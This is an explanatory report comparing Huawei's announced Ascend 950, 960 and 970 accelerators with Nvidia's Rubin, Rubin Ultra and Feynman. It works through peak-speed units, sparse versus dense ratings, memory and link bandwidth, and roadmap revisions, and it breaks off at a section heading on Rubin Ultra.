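# Huawei's Ascend 950, 960 and 970 against Nvidia's Rubin and Feynman: the projected gap through 2028

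## What is being compared, and in what units

Huawei and Nvidia both design AI accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest designer. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold about half of the AI chips shipped by the five biggest designers up to the end of 2025, and its chips made up more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Huawei, China's leading designer, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025 with its Ascend line.

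Huawei has published plans for the Ascend 950, 960 and 970, due between 2026 and 2028, and Nvidia has published plans for Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman over the same years. Both plans changed during 2026, so any number taken from them needs a date. It also matters whether the number describes an announced chip or a shipped one, or is an outsider's estimate.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia and Huawei design their AI processors, and other companies manufacture them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that the designer sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a factory, or fab, which builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, typically 300 mm across. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, although many of the processor dies in its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C,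 reportedly came from TSMC.

A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" are labels more than measurements, but a smaller number does mean that more transistors fit in each square millimetre. The newest nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC has to use older equipment. Since the turn of 2025, separate US controls have prevented Huawei from legally buying the fast memory that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make, and China still makes little of its own.

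Huawei acknowledges the first of these limits. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote that set out the Ascend plan, its executive Eric Xu (2025) repeated an earlier warning that mainland China will lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

### What is inside an accelerator

In this report, "chip" means the package, the finished device that a customer buys. A package may hold several dies, each a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. People also use "chip" for a single die.

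The logic die does the arithmetic. Epoch AI notes in its September 2026 comparison of the two companies that this die cannot grow much beyond 850 mm². Designers therefore now place two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits next to them. Logic and memory rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon used only to carry thousands of very short wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package.

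Counting dies for one system and packages for another can distort a comparison by a factor of two. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, after its 144 dies, and renamed it NVL72 in 2026, after its 72 packages. Before the change, Xu said that Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips would have 56.8 times as many processors as the Nvidia rack. That ratio comes from dividing Huawei's packages by Nvidia's dies. Counting packages for both gives a ratio of about 114.

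Memory is compared on capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data fits next to the processor, in gigabytes (GB). Bandwidth is how fast the chip can read or write data, in terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the usual baseline, has 80 GB of capacity and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth.

Whether a chip's arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth limits performance depends on the work. A language model answers a request in two stages: prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt, and decode, in which it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory per second, or about 590 operations per byte. During decode for a single user, the chip performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each one-byte weight it reads, so its arithmetic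 units are idle nearly all the time. During prefill of a 2,000-token prompt, it can use each weight 2,000 times per read, or roughly 4,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Operators reduce the idle time in decode by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them, but it must still read each user's stored context separately.

Prefill runs faster with more compute and decode with more memory bandwidth, so Huawei has designed two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic die but different memory.

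Large models also need many chips that constantly exchange data. The group of chips joined by a system's fastest network is called its scale-up domain, and software can treat the group as one machine. In Nvidia's NVL72, the domain is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei calls its version, which has hundreds to thousands of chips, a SuperPoD. Nvidia advertises a link speed of 1.8 TB/s for each Blackwell chip, but that is the total for both directions, and a chip can send only 0.9 TB/s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's advertised 2 TB/s for the Ascend 950 probably counts both directions as well.

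Finally, programmers use the hardware through software, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. The software greatly affects how much of a chip's rated speed a customer gets, though not the rated speed itself.

### Peak speed, number formats and zeros

Designers rate their chips in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion FLOPS, a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion, and an exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is a million trillion. The ratings are theoretical peaks, and system figures are usually the chip's peak multiplied by the number of chips. For example, Huawei's figure of 8 EFLOPS for its planned 8,192-chip system is 8,192 times each chip's peak of 1 PFLOPS.

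The peak depends on how precisely the chip represents each number. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses eight, and FP4 uses four, which allows at most 16 different values. Less precise numbers need less circuitry, and Epoch AI's overview gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. The H100 fits this rule almost exactly, with 989 TFLOPS at FP16 and 1,979 at FP8. Huawei's announced figures for the Ascend 950 also fit, at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4.

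Nvidia's recent chips offer a second way to double the number. They can skip some multiplications by zero if the developer has first pruned the model so that the zeros fall in a regular pattern. Nvidia calls this feature structured sparsity and says that it doubles the speed of standard operations. Speed without it is called dense throughput. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 3,958 TFLOPS at FP8, with an asterisk. According to a note in *H100*, a guide for users of the University of Tübingen's computing cluster, the asterisk means that the figure assumes sparsity, and the dense figure is half as large.

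The Ascend 950 has about half the dense FP8 throughput of the H100, at 1 PFLOPS against 1,979 TFLOPS. Mismatched figures distort the comparison. The Ascend looks a quarter as fast if its 1 PFLOPS is compared with Nvidia's 3,958 TFLOPS, which assumes sparsity. The two chips look equal if Huawei's FP4 figure of 2 PFLOPS is compared with Nvidia's FP8 figure of 1,979 TFLOPS.

### TPP and the H100-equivalent

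Two derived units try to get around the problem of formats. Total processing performance (TPP) comes from American export law, specifically the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and since the industry counts that as two operations, 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the TFLOPS figure on the datasheet. For the H100 at FP8, then,

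TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

At FP16 the result is 989 × 16 = 15,824, practically the same, because the lower speed and the longer numbers cancel out. The Ascend 950 comes to 8,000 in either of its announced formats. The results differ when a chip is designed to favour one format. For example, a chip that is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8 has a higher TPP at FP4. In such cases the regulation uses the highest value, and it always uses dense throughput. One of its thresholds for controlled chips is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

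The H100-equivalent is simpler. It states an amount of compute as the number of H100s with the same peak speed, so Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 throughput by 1,979 TFLOPS. For the Ascend 950 that gives

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51,

and a million of them would count as about 505,000 H100-equivalents.

The older Ascend 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by the H100's 989 TFLOPS instead. That speed is slightly uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the notes to Epoch AI's sales database, uses a range of 780 to 800 TFLOPS for the 910C and a much wider one, 280 to 400, for the earlier 910B. The 910C therefore counts as roughly 0.8 of an H100. That is more than the newer Ascend 950, partly because Huawei made the 950's logic dies smaller.

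Neither unit measures memory, links or software. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the think tank IFP points out that the H200 runs trained models faster because it has the same logic die with more and better HBM. At least one export rule now takes memory into account. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered exports of some chips to China case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

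The omission can matter a lot, though it is hard to say how much in general. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's work, includes a November 2026 estimate based on an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a reasonable unit for comparing the raw speed of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, but a poor guide to how they perform on any job limited by memory.

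### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People who ask how far Huawei is behind may want any of three answers. The gap per chip is a ratio of speeds at one date: Nvidia's best chip divided by Huawei's. The lag is a length of time, namely how long ago Nvidia first sold a chip as fast as the one Huawei sells now. The output gap compares all the compute that each company produces in a year, which is speed per chip multiplied by the number of chips. (A year's output is also different from the stock of chips already running in data centres.)

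These need not move together. Suppose a leader and a follower have the following record, in invented units:

| | Year 5 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed per chip | 10 | 50 |
| Follower's speed per chip | 2 | 5 |
| **Gap per chip** | **5×** | **10×** |
| When the leader first sold a chip at the follower's speed | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| **Lag** | **4 years** | **3 years** |
| Leader's output | 6 million chips, 60 million units of compute | 8 million chips, 400 million units |
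| Follower's output | 0.5 million chips, 1 million units | 4 million chips, 20 million units |
| **Output gap** | **60×** | **20×** |

In two years, the follower's speed per chip has fallen by half relative to the leader's, but its lag has shortened by a year and the output gap has shrunk to a third of its earlier size. Either "falling behind" or "catching up" would be an accurate headline, depending on the measure.

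A follower can narrow the output gap by opening more production lines, even if its chips don't improve. The gap per chip can grow much larger even when the follower's lag in years stays the same. If the leader's chips get faster by a steady factor each year, the gap per chip is that factor raised to the power of the lag in years. Epoch AI's overview puts the growth in speed per chip across the industry at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and at that pace a four-year lag is a gap of 1.6⁴, or about 6.6×. If the leader's pace rises to a doubling every year, the same lag becomes a gap of 16×.

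Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison gives all three measures for Huawei and Nvidia. Per chip, Nvidia's B300, a late version of Blackwell, delivers 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei lags by three to four years. It expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and Nvidia's are, on average, six to seven times as fast.

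## What Huawei has announced for the Ascend 950, 960 and 970

Huawei set out its plan in two keynotes at its annual conference in Shanghai. In September 2025, Xu announced the Ascend 950PR, 950DT, 960 and 970, and said Huawei would generally release a generation a year and double computing power each time. In September 2026, David Wang, a deputy chairman, moved the 960's release earlier, split it into two products and added an Ascend 980 for 2029.

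The table combines figures from the two keynotes and includes the older 910C for comparison. All speeds are announced peaks per chip, and the dates for the newer chips are Huawei's targets.

| Chip | Date given in 2025 | Date given in 2026 | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | on sale | – | no FP8 | no FP4 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.78 TB/s |
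| 950PR | Q1 2026 | no new date | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | no new date | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027, as "960" | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | up to 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s (2025 figure) |
| 960PR | Q4 2027, as "960" | Q3 2027 | not given | 8 | not given | not given | not given |
| 970 (goals) | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
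| 980 | – | 2029 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Xu's speech. The rest, including the 950PR's memory, the 960's link speed and the 970's memory, come from *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, a Tom's Hardware article on the 2025 plan. The 2026 figures for the 960DT and 960PR are Wang's, as reported by 李 (2026) in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* for the Chinese technology site Zhidx.

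The 970's numbers are goals. Xu said in 2025 that Huawei was "still working out some of its specs" and planned "for the time being" to double the 960's computing power and link bandwidth and to raise its memory bandwidth by at least 1.5 times. Wang gave no numbers for the 970 a year later. In its release on his keynote, which appears in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei promises only that computing power will double again with the 970 and 980 and memory and links will improve substantially. The table's 288 GB for the 970 may therefore be out of date, since it is no more than the 960DT has. Wang also gave a year for the 970 but no quarter, so his date doesn't confirm or change the fourth quarter of 2028.

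### One die, two products

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and for recommendation systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. Xu said both jobs depend more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. The 950DT is for decode and model training, which need faster memory and links.

Huawei says it developed both memories itself. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, the cheaper of the two, which Xu described as more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E, two generations of the industry's standard high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, which has 2.5 times the bandwidth of HiBL 1.0. *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*, in Tom's Hardware, called the idea of in-house memory rivaling SK Hynix's and Samsung's a "pretty bold claim", and China made very little HBM at the time.

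A simple case shows what the faster memory buys. Suppose that a model has 80 GB of weights and one user. For every token it writes, the chip has to read all 80 GB, which takes

80 GB ÷ 1.6 TB/s = 50 milliseconds on the 950PR,

80 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 20 milliseconds on the 950DT.

The 950PR could therefore generate at most 20 tokens a second, and the 950DT at most 50. They would process a long prompt (prefill) at about the same speed, because arithmetic limits that stage and both chips use the same die. The 950PR can do about 625 FP8 operations for each byte it reads, close to the H100's 590, while the 950DT can do 250. An operator who used the 950DT for prefill would be paying for bandwidth that went mostly unused.

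Splitting the work also has drawbacks, because the operator has to move each user's stored context from the prefill chips to the decode chips and guess in advance how many of each to buy.

### The speed grades

Xu's round figures describe the fastest 950. Huawei's architecture white paper for the chip also lists slower grades, which differ in how many cores are active. Each core has one unit for multiplying matrices, which Huawei calls a Cube core, and two smaller units for other arithmetic, called Vector cores.

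| Grade | Cores | FP4, TFLOPS | FP8, TFLOPS | FP16, TFLOPS | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, fastest | 36 | 2,007 | 1,034 | 547 | 144 GB at 4 TB/s |
| 950PR, faster | 32 | 1,784 | 919 | 486 | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s |
| 950PR, slower | 28 | 1,561 | 804 | 425 | 112 GB at 1.4 TB/s |

The 950DT also comes in versions with 32 or 28 cores, and with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. Each core runs at about 28.7 TFLOPS in FP8 in every version. This is what we would expect if Huawei were switching off faulty cores and selling the rest of the die, as chip companies commonly do, though it could also be reserving the best dies for particular customers.

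The ratings are slightly generous, because they add the Cube and Vector cores together. According to the white paper, the Cube cores run FP8 at twice their FP16 rate and FP4 at four times. The published totals rise by less than that, which makes it possible to separate the two parts. Let *m* be the Cube cores' speed at FP16 and *v* the Vector cores' contribution, and assume that *v* is the same in every format. For the fastest 950DT,

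m + v = 547

2m + v = 1,034,

so m = 487 and v = 60. As a check, 4m + v = 2,008, which matches the published FP4 speed to within rounding. The matrix units alone therefore reach about 974 TFLOPS at FP8. Matrix multiplication is most of the work in a language model, and Nvidia's headline figures for the H100 count only its matrix units, so a strict comparison would take about 6% off Huawei's number.

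The grades make a bigger difference. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 lists 58.8 PFLOPS at FP8 for a cabinet of 64 950DTs. That is 919 TFLOPS per chip, which is the 32-core grade. Huawei's page for the Atlas 650E, a smaller server with eight 950DTs, lists 6.43 PFLOPS, or 804 TFLOPS per chip, which is the 28-core grade. The chips in both systems have 96 GB of memory. The Atlas 350 card also appears to use the 28-core version of its chip, the 950PR, since Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists the card at 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 with up to 112 GB.

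So none of these three products reaches the full speed announced in the 2025 keynote, which affects estimates of Huawei's total output. A million of the 28-core grade count as about 406,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 505,000 for a million chips at 1 PFLOPS.

The white paper also settles how Huawei counts link bandwidth. It lists 72 lanes that each carry 112 gigabits a second, and

72 × 112 ÷ 8 = 1,008 GB/s

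in one direction. The advertised 2 TB/s therefore counts both directions, as Epoch AI suspected. In the Atlas 950 cabinet each chip gets 1.68 TB/s by the same count. A 650E working alone gives each chip 784 GB/s, the same as the 910C, and needs a second server beside it to reach 1.68 TB/s.

### What the 950 does not improve

The 950 is slower than the chip it replaces at 16-bit arithmetic. Xu put the 910C system at up to 300 PFLOPS over 384 chips, or about 781 TFLOPS per chip, and Tom's Hardware rounds this to 800. The fastest 950DT reaches 547, a drop of 30%. In TPP, the export-law measure that multiplies speed by bit length, the two chips compare as follows:

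910C: 781 × 16 ≈ 12,500

950DT: 547 × 16 ≈ 8,750.

The 950DT scores a little lower at FP8 (8,272) and at FP4 (8,028), so the 16-bit result is its best.

Huawei's gain is in the shorter formats. The 910C has no FP8 or FP4 circuitry, so it must run models stored in those formats in another one. If it runs them at 16 bits, the best 950DT is about 1.3 times as fast as the 910C with an FP8 model and 2.6 times as fast with an FP4 model. Inference has been moving towards short formats, so the tradeoff makes sense for a company that cannot get more transistors from its factories, but it doesn't suit anyone whose training runs still depend on 16 bits.

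Huawei's case for the tradeoff rests partly on HiF8, its own 8-bit format. Xu said HiF8 is nearly as precise as FP16 and as efficient as FP8. If that holds up in training, developers could move much of their 16-bit work to HiF8 and get 1,034 TFLOPS instead of the 781 they got on the 910C. They would first have to adapt their models to a format that Nvidia's chips don't support.

Xu's projections for whole systems are consistent with this. He said the planned 8,192-chip system would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip 910C system. It has 21.3 times as many chips, so training speed per chip would fall by about a fifth. For inference, he projected a 26.5-fold gain with the help of FP4, or about 1.24 times the performance per chip. Part of the shortfall may come from the extra communication in a larger system, so these ratios don't isolate the performance of the chip itself.

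The 950DT has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Its 144 GB version also has more capacity, but the 96 GB version that Huawei lists for the Atlas 950 and 650E has a quarter less than the 910C. The 950PR has at most half the 910C's bandwidth. Xu said each new chip would double its predecessor's memory bandwidth, but in the published figures only the 960 does.

Links improve the most, by about 2.5 times. The 950 also reads memory in smaller pieces, fetching 128 bytes at a time where the 910C fetches at least 512, so a program that needs scattered 128-byte records no longer discards three quarters of what it reads. Recommendation systems, which look up many small entries in very large tables, should benefit. Peak speed ratings don't reflect these changes, which may offset some of the loss for customers who need them.

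### The 960's new dates

Huawei says the 960DT will be "ready" in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. *华为“韬定律”新进展*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), notes that the 2025 plan gave a single date for the whole 960 series. Both chips are therefore ahead of the same target, the fourth quarter of 2027.

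Customers may not be able to buy the chip as soon as it is ready. English-language coverage such as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) describes a "launch" in the first quarter, but according to 李, the first large systems with the chip go on sale in the second quarter of 2027 if air-cooled and in the third if liquid-cooled. For buyers of those systems, that is one or two quarters earlier than Xu's original date for the chip to be "available".

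Huawei attributes the faster schedule to what it calls the Tau law, a design principle based on "time scaling". The revision also changes the order of release. The 960's decode and training chip is now due before its prefill chip, whereas the 950's prefill chip was due three quarters before its decode and training chip. If both dates hold, the 960DT will be ready only a quarter after the date Huawei originally set for the 950DT, which could give some customers a reason to wait.

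### Two figures in dispute

Some accounts imply that the 960 will have 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while others give 9.6 TB/s. The lower figure comes from Xu's speech, in which he said the 960 would have twice the memory bandwidth of the 950, based on the 950DT's 4 TB/s. Wang gave 9.6 TB/s in 2026, which is the figure to use.

The 9.6 TB/s figure does not seem to be an upgrade, since it was already in Tom's Hardware's table of the 2025 plan. The same table lists 14.4 TB/s for the 970, exactly 1.5 times 9.6, which matches Xu's description of the increase from one chip to the next. The same increase from 8 TB/s would give 12 TB/s. "Twice" most likely loosely meant 2.4 times.

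Sources also disagree about the 960PR's FP4 speed. The 2025 plan had one Ascend 960, at 4 PFLOPS. The headline of Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes the 960PR as doubling expectations, which would mean 8 PFLOPS. 李 reports 8 PFLOPS for the 960PR directly from Wang's keynote, and 中财网's *华为昇腾960性能翻倍 NPO规模化商用引爆AI基建链* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, also gives 8 as the maximum for the series. So the 4 PFLOPS figure applies to the 960DT and the 8 PFLOPS figure to the 960PR.

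Huawei's system figures fit the lower speed for the 960DT. The company's release on its new 4,096-chip system, carried by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), gives totals of 8 EFLOPS at FP8 and 16 EFLOPS at FP4, which works out to about 2 and 3.9 PFLOPS per chip.

How the 960PR reaches 8 PFLOPS at FP4 is less clear. The two 950 products share a die and have the same peak speed, so the 960 pair must differ in some way that the 950 pair does not. The 960PR might have twice as much logic silicon, in which case it should also reach about 4 PFLOPS at FP8. Or Huawei might have added FP4 circuitry and left FP8 at 2 PFLOPS, which would speed up only 4-bit work. Reports of Wang's keynote don't include the 960PR's FP8 speed, which would settle the question. Until Huawei publishes it, an FP8 comparison for 2027 has to use the 960DT, and an FP4 comparison should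 specify which 960 it uses.

The 960PR also makes the later plan harder to interpret, because its 8 PFLOPS already matches the FP4 speed that Xu set as the goal for the 970. When Wang promised that the 970 would double computing power again, he could have meant double the 960DT or double the 960PR. Doubling the 960DT gives Xu's old figures of 4 PFLOPS at FP8 and 8 at FP4, while doubling the 960PR would give 16 at FP4. The first reading is safer because it matches the only figures Huawei has published for the 970. On that reading, the 980 would reach 8 PFLOPS at FP8 in 2029.

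The 960 would double the 950's computing power but raise its link bandwidth only from 2 to 2.2 TB/s, leaving it with nearly twice as much computing power per unit of link bandwidth. The 970 would keep that ratio about the same, because its computing power and its link bandwidth, at 4 TB/s, would both roughly double. Xu also promised that the 960 would have twice as many ports as the 950, so each port would carry only a little more than half as much data. More ports let a chip connect directly to more neighbours, which helps in building large systems.

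The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, so doubling it with each generation produces less growth than it seems to. At its announced FP8 speed, the 960DT has a TPP of 16,000, 28% more than the 910C had two years earlier. If Huawei meets its goal for the 970, that chip will have a TPP of 32,000 in late 2028, about 2.6 times the 910C's. That is growth of a little under 30% a year from early 2025.

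## What Nvidia has announced through 2028, and what it has changed

Nvidia plans three products for the years Huawei's roadmap covers: Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. It presents its plans mainly at GTC, its annual March conference. Rubin is now shipping, with slower memory and links than Nvidia announced in January 2026. According to outside reports, Nvidia has halved the number of processor dies in Rubin Ultra and may cut most of its memory.

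The table gives dense speeds per package, and link bandwidth includes both directions. "Est." marks figures that come from outside sources or are calculated from other figures.

| Chip | Date | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | on sale | about 5 (est.) | 13.5–15 (est.) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1,000–1,400 W (est., all Blackwell) |
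| Rubin | shipped by October 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1,800–2,300 W (est.) |
| Rubin Ultra, four dies | 2027 | about 35 (est.) | about 70 (est.) | 1 TB | not given | 3.6 TB/s (est.) | not given |
| Rubin Ultra, two dies (reported) | 2027 | about 17.5 (est.) | about 35 (est.) | 192 or 256 GB in tests | not given | not given | not given |
| Feynman | 2028 | not given | not given | custom HBM, size not given | not given | not given | not given |

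Rubin's figures, except for power, come from Nvidia's specification page as of November 2026. The B300's speeds have to be pieced together from other sources. Epoch AI gives it 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the GB200, the rack version of the first Blackwell chip, at 10 PFLOPS and the GB300, the rack version of the B300, at 50% more, which makes 15 PFLOPS. The rack version probably runs faster because it has a higher power limit. *Vera Rubin* also puts Rubin's FP8 speed at about 3.5 times the GB200's, which implies 5 PFLOPS for the GB200. The B300's upgrade was to FP4, so 5 PFLOPS is a reasonable estimate for its FP8 speed too.

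Nvidia's page doesn't give the wattage of a single Rubin chip, but it lists 40,000 chips for a 100-megawatt site. That is 2,500 W of site power per chip, which also has to cover the CPUs, switches and cooling. Chu and colleagues report two default settings, one at 1,800 W for efficiency and one at 2,300 W for speed. The higher setting raises the rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. Nvidia appears to have assumed a setting at or near 1,800 W, since 2,300 W would leave only 200 W per chip for everything else.

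### One chip, two FP4 speeds

Nvidia lists Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for "NVFP4 inference" and 35 PFLOPS for "NVFP4 training". NVFP4 is Nvidia's own 4-bit format. According to the footnotes, the inference figure is sparse, meaning it assumes the chip can skip some zeros, and the training figure is dense. An inference job with no zeros to skip would also top out at 35 PFLOPS.

Rubin finds and skips zeros that are already in the data flowing through the chip. Developers don't have to change their models, and the answers should stay the same. The older method, structured sparsity, required developers to force two of every four values to zero. This made models less accurate, and Chu and colleagues write that programmers basically ignored the feature.

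How close a real job gets to 50 PFLOPS depends on how many zeros it contains. Suppose that every skipped multiplication saves exactly its share of the time. To go from 35 to 50, the chip would have to skip

1 − 35 ÷ 50 = 30% of its multiplications.

SemiAnalysis expects this method to be more widely adopted than the old one because it works automatically. But SemiAnalysis also reports that many engineers doubt the method will work well, and it thinks the 50 PFLOPS figure may turn out to be "purely marketing".

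A fair comparison with Huawei uses Nvidia's 35-petaflop figure, because Huawei's FP4 speeds are four times its matrix units' FP16 speed and include no speedup from skipping zeros. Using the 50-petaflop figure would inflate the gap by 43%.

Nvidia's comparisons mix sparse and dense figures. Its claim that Rubin has five times Blackwell's compute comes from comparing Rubin's 50 sparse PFLOPS with the GB200's 10 dense PFLOPS. In dense PFLOPS, Rubin has 3.5 times the compute of the GB200 and about 2.3 times that of the newer GB300. According to a footnote in Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, a chart of inference throughput also uses sparse FP4 for an eight-chip Rubin server and dense FP4 for the Blackwell server.

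The 3.5-fold gain over the GB200 is easy to account for. Rubin has 224 cores where Blackwell has 160. Each core's matrix unit is twice as wide, and the clock runs at 2.38 GHz, up from 1.90:

(224 ÷ 160) × 2 × (2.38 ÷ 1.90) ≈ 3.5.

Nvidia widened Rubin's matrix units only for FP8 and FP4, so FP16 speed rose just 1.6-fold, to 4 PFLOPS. Rubin's TPP, the performance measure used in export law, is 140,000 at FP8 and FP4 but 64,000 at FP16. Huawei took this trade-off further with the Ascend 950, whose FP16 speed fell. At FP8, one Rubin is equivalent to about 8.8 H100s (17,500 ÷ 1,979 TFLOPS).

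### Rubin's memory and links

Nvidia has changed Rubin's memory bandwidth twice. It advertised 13 TB/s at GTC in 2025 and 22 TB/s in January 2026, after asking its memory suppliers for much faster HBM to match a rival chip from AMD. In February, Chu and colleagues reported that the suppliers were struggling to reach that speed and predicted first shipments nearer 20 TB/s. Nvidia's June datasheet still listed 22 TB/s as a preliminary figure.

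At the end of October, Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that Nvidia had quietly edited the specification sheet. A Hungarian technology site set the old and new numbers side by side in PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −12.7% |
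| Link bandwidth per chip | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −16.7% |
| Memory bandwidth, NVL72 rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | −11% |
| Link bandwidth, NVL72 rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s | −17% |
| Memory, eight-chip server | 2.3 TB | 2 TB | −13% |
| Memory bandwidth, eight-chip server | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s | −26% |

Compute speeds stayed the same, and the rack's ordinary network connections to other racks got slightly faster, from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s.

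The 19.2 TB/s figure looks final. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), citing the hardware site ServeTheHome, describes the new numbers as Nvidia's final specifications. The 19.2 TB/s is still 48% more than Nvidia first promised in 2025.

The cut in Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s slows decode most. For a chip serving one user from a model with 80 GB of weights, it lowers the maximum speed from 275 tokens a second to 240. It should barely affect prefill. Rubin can now do about 910 FP8 operations for each byte it reads, up from roughly 800 under the January figures and 590 on the H100, so memory bandwidth will limit more kinds of work.

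Each Rubin chip in the eight-chip server has about 250 GB of memory at 16 TB/s, roughly 15% less bandwidth than in the rack version. The table shows the rack version, which Nvidia promotes most.

### What had shipped by November 2026

Nvidia announced on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips and 36 Vera CPUs, ["has shipped"]. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the platform's first-quarter sales at $20 billion. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter, which ended on 25 October, so Vera Rubin accounted for just under a fifth, a large share for a first quarter.

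Those sales include CPUs, switches and whole racks, so the total can't be converted directly into a number of Rubin chips. But it does confirm that Rubin arrived in volume in 2026, as planned. That was less certain in the spring, when Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that a redesign of the chip's heat spreader had delayed production.

### Chips for prefill and decode

Nvidia also planned a cheaper chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, on much the same reasoning as Huawei's 950PR. It was to use graphics memory instead of HBM, and TechSpot reported a rating of 8 EFLOPS for a rack that combined it with ordinary Rubins. By February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected Nvidia to sell the CPX only in a rack of its own. They also reported that Nvidia was considering versions with HBM, because other types of memory had risen so much in price that using graphics memory no longer saved much. Nvidia's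 current page lists five kinds of rack for the Vera Rubin platform, none of them for the CPX.

One of the five is for decode. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia*, SemiAnalysis's account of GTC 2026, that Nvidia paid the start-up Groq $20 billion to license its designs and hire most of its staff. Groq's third-generation chip performs 1.2 PFLOPS at FP8. Instead of HBM, it has 500 MB of very fast memory on the die, compared with Rubin's 288 GB, so a model has to be split across many of these chips. The Rubin chips store each user's context and do the calculations that depend on it, while the Groq chips do the other large part of the work for each token.

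Samsung makes the Groq chip on an older process, so Nvidia can add it without giving up any TSMC wafers or HBM. Counting only Rubin chips will therefore understate Nvidia's decode capacity.

### Rubin Ultra's missing dies

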